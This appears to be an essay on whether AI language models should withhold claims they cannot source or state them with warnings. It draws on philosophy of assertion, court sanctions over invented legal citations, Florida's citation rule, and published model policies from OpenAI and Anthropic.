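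Jennifer Lackey argued in "Norms of Assertion" (2007) that a speaker can properly assert a claim without knowing it, as long as it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it. In one of her examples, a teacher with creationist beliefs tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe the statement, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but she seems right to teach it. Lackey's standard is easier to apply to language models than a knowledge requirement, because an evaluator can examine the evidence for a claim without deciding whether a model believes anything.

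Neither standard requires a document for every claim, since people know many things without remembering where they learned them. Both standards also apply mainly to flat statements. In the lottery example, I can properly tell you that your ticket almost certainly lost, because I know that. By the same reasoning, a model can call an unsourced claim "probably true", as long as the probability is accurate. The debate therefore supports a ban on stating poorly supported claims flatly, but it doesn't show that a model should withhold them.

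Lackey later described a case that raises a problem for citations too. An oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a brief word from a competent colleague who reviewed the scans. She may well know the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, because a patient expects a specialist to be able to explain the reasons. A medical model that quotes one line of a guideline could be in the same position, with a source but unable to explain why the recommendation applies to this patient.

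A doctor or lawyer may also lose a licence or pay damages for a false statement, which gives clients some reason to trust what they hear. A model has nothing comparable to lose, so no one's reputation depends on its unsourced claims, whereas a reader can at least hold the author or court responsible for a cited one. This is a good reason to prefer sourced claims. It doesn't show whether unsourced claims should be withheld or given with a warning, because a professional who reads the answer, or the company that sells the model, could take responsibility for them.

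### When silence is the worse option

Many people have no lawyer or doctor to ask. Without an uncertain answer, a tenant facing eviction may have to guess. Liu and colleagues note that courts have recognised this, and that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI. But these people are also among the least able to check an answer, so a vague warning does little to help them. They need a warning that specifies what to check and where, with contact details such as the court clerk's phone number.

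Much sound knowledge also has no published source. A nurse may know how to calm a frightened child before an injection, and a clerk may know which forms a particular judge tends to send back. A rule that admits only published claims would favour whatever people happen to write down. This should trouble Wachter and colleagues, who want models to represent a plurality of sources and fear that models will homogenise knowledge. The problem is smaller for claims that a model can derive. If a guideline gives a dose per kilogram, the model can cite it and show the multiplication for a particular child's weight, even if no document states the result.

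Sources can also be wrong. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited invented cases, and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. For a short time, a tool that withheld every unsourced claim could still have cited *Varghese* from a leading legal database.

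The publishers corrected this within days. They removed the text, added disclaimers and showed the fake case only as an image. By June 2026 just one other court had cited it, in a decision about the dangers of invented cases. *Varghese* is notorious, so this is weak evidence that such warnings work in general. But it does show an advantage of sources, since a publisher can fix an incorrect document for everyone but can't fix a false claim in a model's parametric knowledge.

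Other correct claims have a source that the model can't open because it is behind a paywall. If the model knows which journal or database is likely to have the answer, it can name it without stating the claim. A hospital doctor with a subscription could then look up the answer in a minute. A paywall is a better reason to give the claim with a warning when the user is a patient at home, who couldn't look it up.

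People who get no answer may turn to a less careful tool, which would undo part of the benefit of withholding. This matters most when someone needs an answer immediately and will take the first one available. A lawyer with a month to write a brief is more likely to search a legal database.

### Who is asking, and what happens if the answer is wrong?

Which of these arguments applies depends mostly on who the user is, whether they can check the claim in time, and whether they can undo a mistake. The table applies these factors to five invented cases in which the model has found no source.

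| User and question | Can they check in time? | Can they undo an error? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer with a month to write a brief asks for cases on a point | Yes, in a database | Yes, until filing | Give possible cases as unverified leads |
| A tenant without a lawyer asks for tomorrow's filing deadline | Perhaps, by calling the court | Often not | Give the earliest plausible deadline with a warning, and explain how to confirm it |
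| A pharmacist asks for a child's maximum dose | Usually, in a reference book | Perhaps not | Withhold the figure and name the reference |
| A parent asks whether the tablets a child swallowed are harmless | No | Perhaps not | Tell them to call poison control or an ambulance now |
| A programmer asks which line causes a crash on a test machine | Yes, by running the code | Yes | Answer, with a brief warning |

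The pharmacist and the parent may both be unable to undo an error. Withholding the figure does the pharmacist little harm, because the pharmacist can easily look it up. The parent has no time to look anything up, so a bare refusal would be dangerous, but so would an unsourced reassurance. The model should give the advice that does least harm if it is wrong. If it tells the parent to phone for help and the tablets turn out to be harmless, the parent has made an unnecessary call. Likewise, it should give the tenant the earliest plausible deadline, because filing early usually does much less harm than filing late.

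A model often can't determine which of these people is using it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assistant rarely has full information about the user's situation or the safeguards that exist outside the conversation. A hospital or law firm knows who uses its system and can set a stricter rule for them. A general chatbot has to ask, or assume that the user can't check.

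### What courts require

In the United States, lawyers' professional duties already cover what they take from an AI model. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, and that how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. It adds that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, but each state decides which rules its own lawyers must follow.

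Courts have been less flexible about citations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had filed briefs containing invented quotations, and the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers must carefully check the accuracy of every citation they present. The duty applies whatever tool they use, including one from a trusted company, and they can't leave the checking to unsupervised staff.

Florida has extended a similar duty to everyone who files in court, including people without lawyers. Under an amendment in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), in force since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, a court can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

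The wording is stricter than Lackey's standard in one respect, because a reasonable belief is not enough. Another part of the rule requires good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about citations has no such limit. A person who reasonably trusted a legal database that contained *Varghese* could therefore still breach the clause, although the court wouldn't have to punish them. The rule also doesn't define "accurately cited", so it isn't clear whether citing a real case that doesn't support the argument would breach it.

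Several Florida courts had required people to disclose that they had used AI and to certify that their filings were accurate. The state's supreme court has now barred these local requirements, and under the new rule the signer makes a promise that applies to each citation, however they found it. A judge can't tell from a blanket warning about AI use which citation to doubt, and if most filings carried one, it would be no more informative than a disclaimer on every chatbot answer.

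### Does the filer's duty excuse the model?

All these rules place responsibility on the person who files, which may weaken the case for restraint by the model. An unsourced suggestion does no harm to a lawyer who checks every citation, and it may lead to a case the lawyer would otherwise have missed. A legal tool that offers a promising lead and marks it as unverified is more useful than one that hides the lead because it can't yet confirm it.

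But the argument holds only if the filer can check. UNC Law Library, drawing on Damien Charlotin's database, counted 1,058 American cases by June 2026 in which courts reported improper use of AI in a filing. About 60% involved people representing themselves. Under Florida's rule they have the same duty as a large law firm, though they often have no access to Westlaw or Lexis.

The threat of punishment has also not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. Liu and colleagues found that such filings kept increasing although judges had moved to harsher sanctions, and they describe sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. By the time a court acts, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have already had to look for cases that don't exist. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal and removed him from the case, but his client then had to wait for a new lawyer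 to write new briefs.

Whoever signs a court filing vouches for it to the judge, but outside court there is often no one with that duty. A patient who reads an answer at home may stop taking a drug without any professional reviewing the decision. Anyone who relies on the filer's duty to justify a less careful model would need a different argument for medicine.

The court rules therefore support treating unsourced claims and invented citations differently. When a statement of law has no citation, the signer has no authority to vouch for and can see that someone still needs to find one. An invented citation makes that work look done. A legal tool can reasonably give a lawyer an unsourced claim with a warning, but it should never present a citation as verified unless it has matched it to a real document.

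### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that lean towards answering and being open about doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version includes honesty and transparency as one of five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information to make their own decisions, among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors.

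In its new Model Spec, OpenAI also warns against paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage objecting to a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. That passage concerns people's goals, which is different from declining for lack of evidence, but a model that silently drops an unsourced claim also makes a choice the user never sees. The model could instead tell the user it has an unsourced answer and give it only if they ask. This respects the user's choice, but most people would probably ask, so the answer would still need a clear warning.

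OpenAI's Model Spec gives some rules more force than others. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, while a model can relax weaker "guidelines" if the context suggests it. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put "Do not lie" in the stronger group and made "Express uncertainty" a guideline. A business that asked for a confident tone might therefore have got fewer warnings without asking for false statements.

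The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet them. The gap can be wide, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

In its constitution of January 2026, which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to acknowledge when it doesn't know. It also says that unhelpfulness has a real downside and is never automatically safe, and it counts needless caveats as a fault. Even if a business instructs it otherwise, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. This would prevent the worst kind of refusal, which leaves the parent in the table with nothing. But neither company has a general rule that its models must have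 a source for every claim they state.

User feedback discourages both withholding and warning. In March 2026 OpenAI responded to feedback by updating GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Someone who just wants an answer sees a withheld claim as a dead end and a warning as a needless caveat. Some of the dead ends and caveats surely were unnecessary, but users can't easily tell which ones, so a company that acts on their complaints could remove useful warnings too.

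### Terms on legal and medical advice

The companies' terms are more defensive than their rules for models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Under its terms of use, customers should not treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that offer the public advice in fields such as law and healthcare to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that they use AI.

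Such terms govern what customers may do, but they don't stop a chatbot from answering a medical question. They work well enough for a business with doctors on its staff. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index and return cited findings. According to the release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, these versions "do not replace professional medical judgment", but a hospital can supply that judgment and check the citations.

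Someone alone at home can't supply it and has probably never read the terms. For that person, the terms are the least useful kind of warning, because they apply equally to a dose copied from a current guideline and one the model made up, and they don't appear near either.
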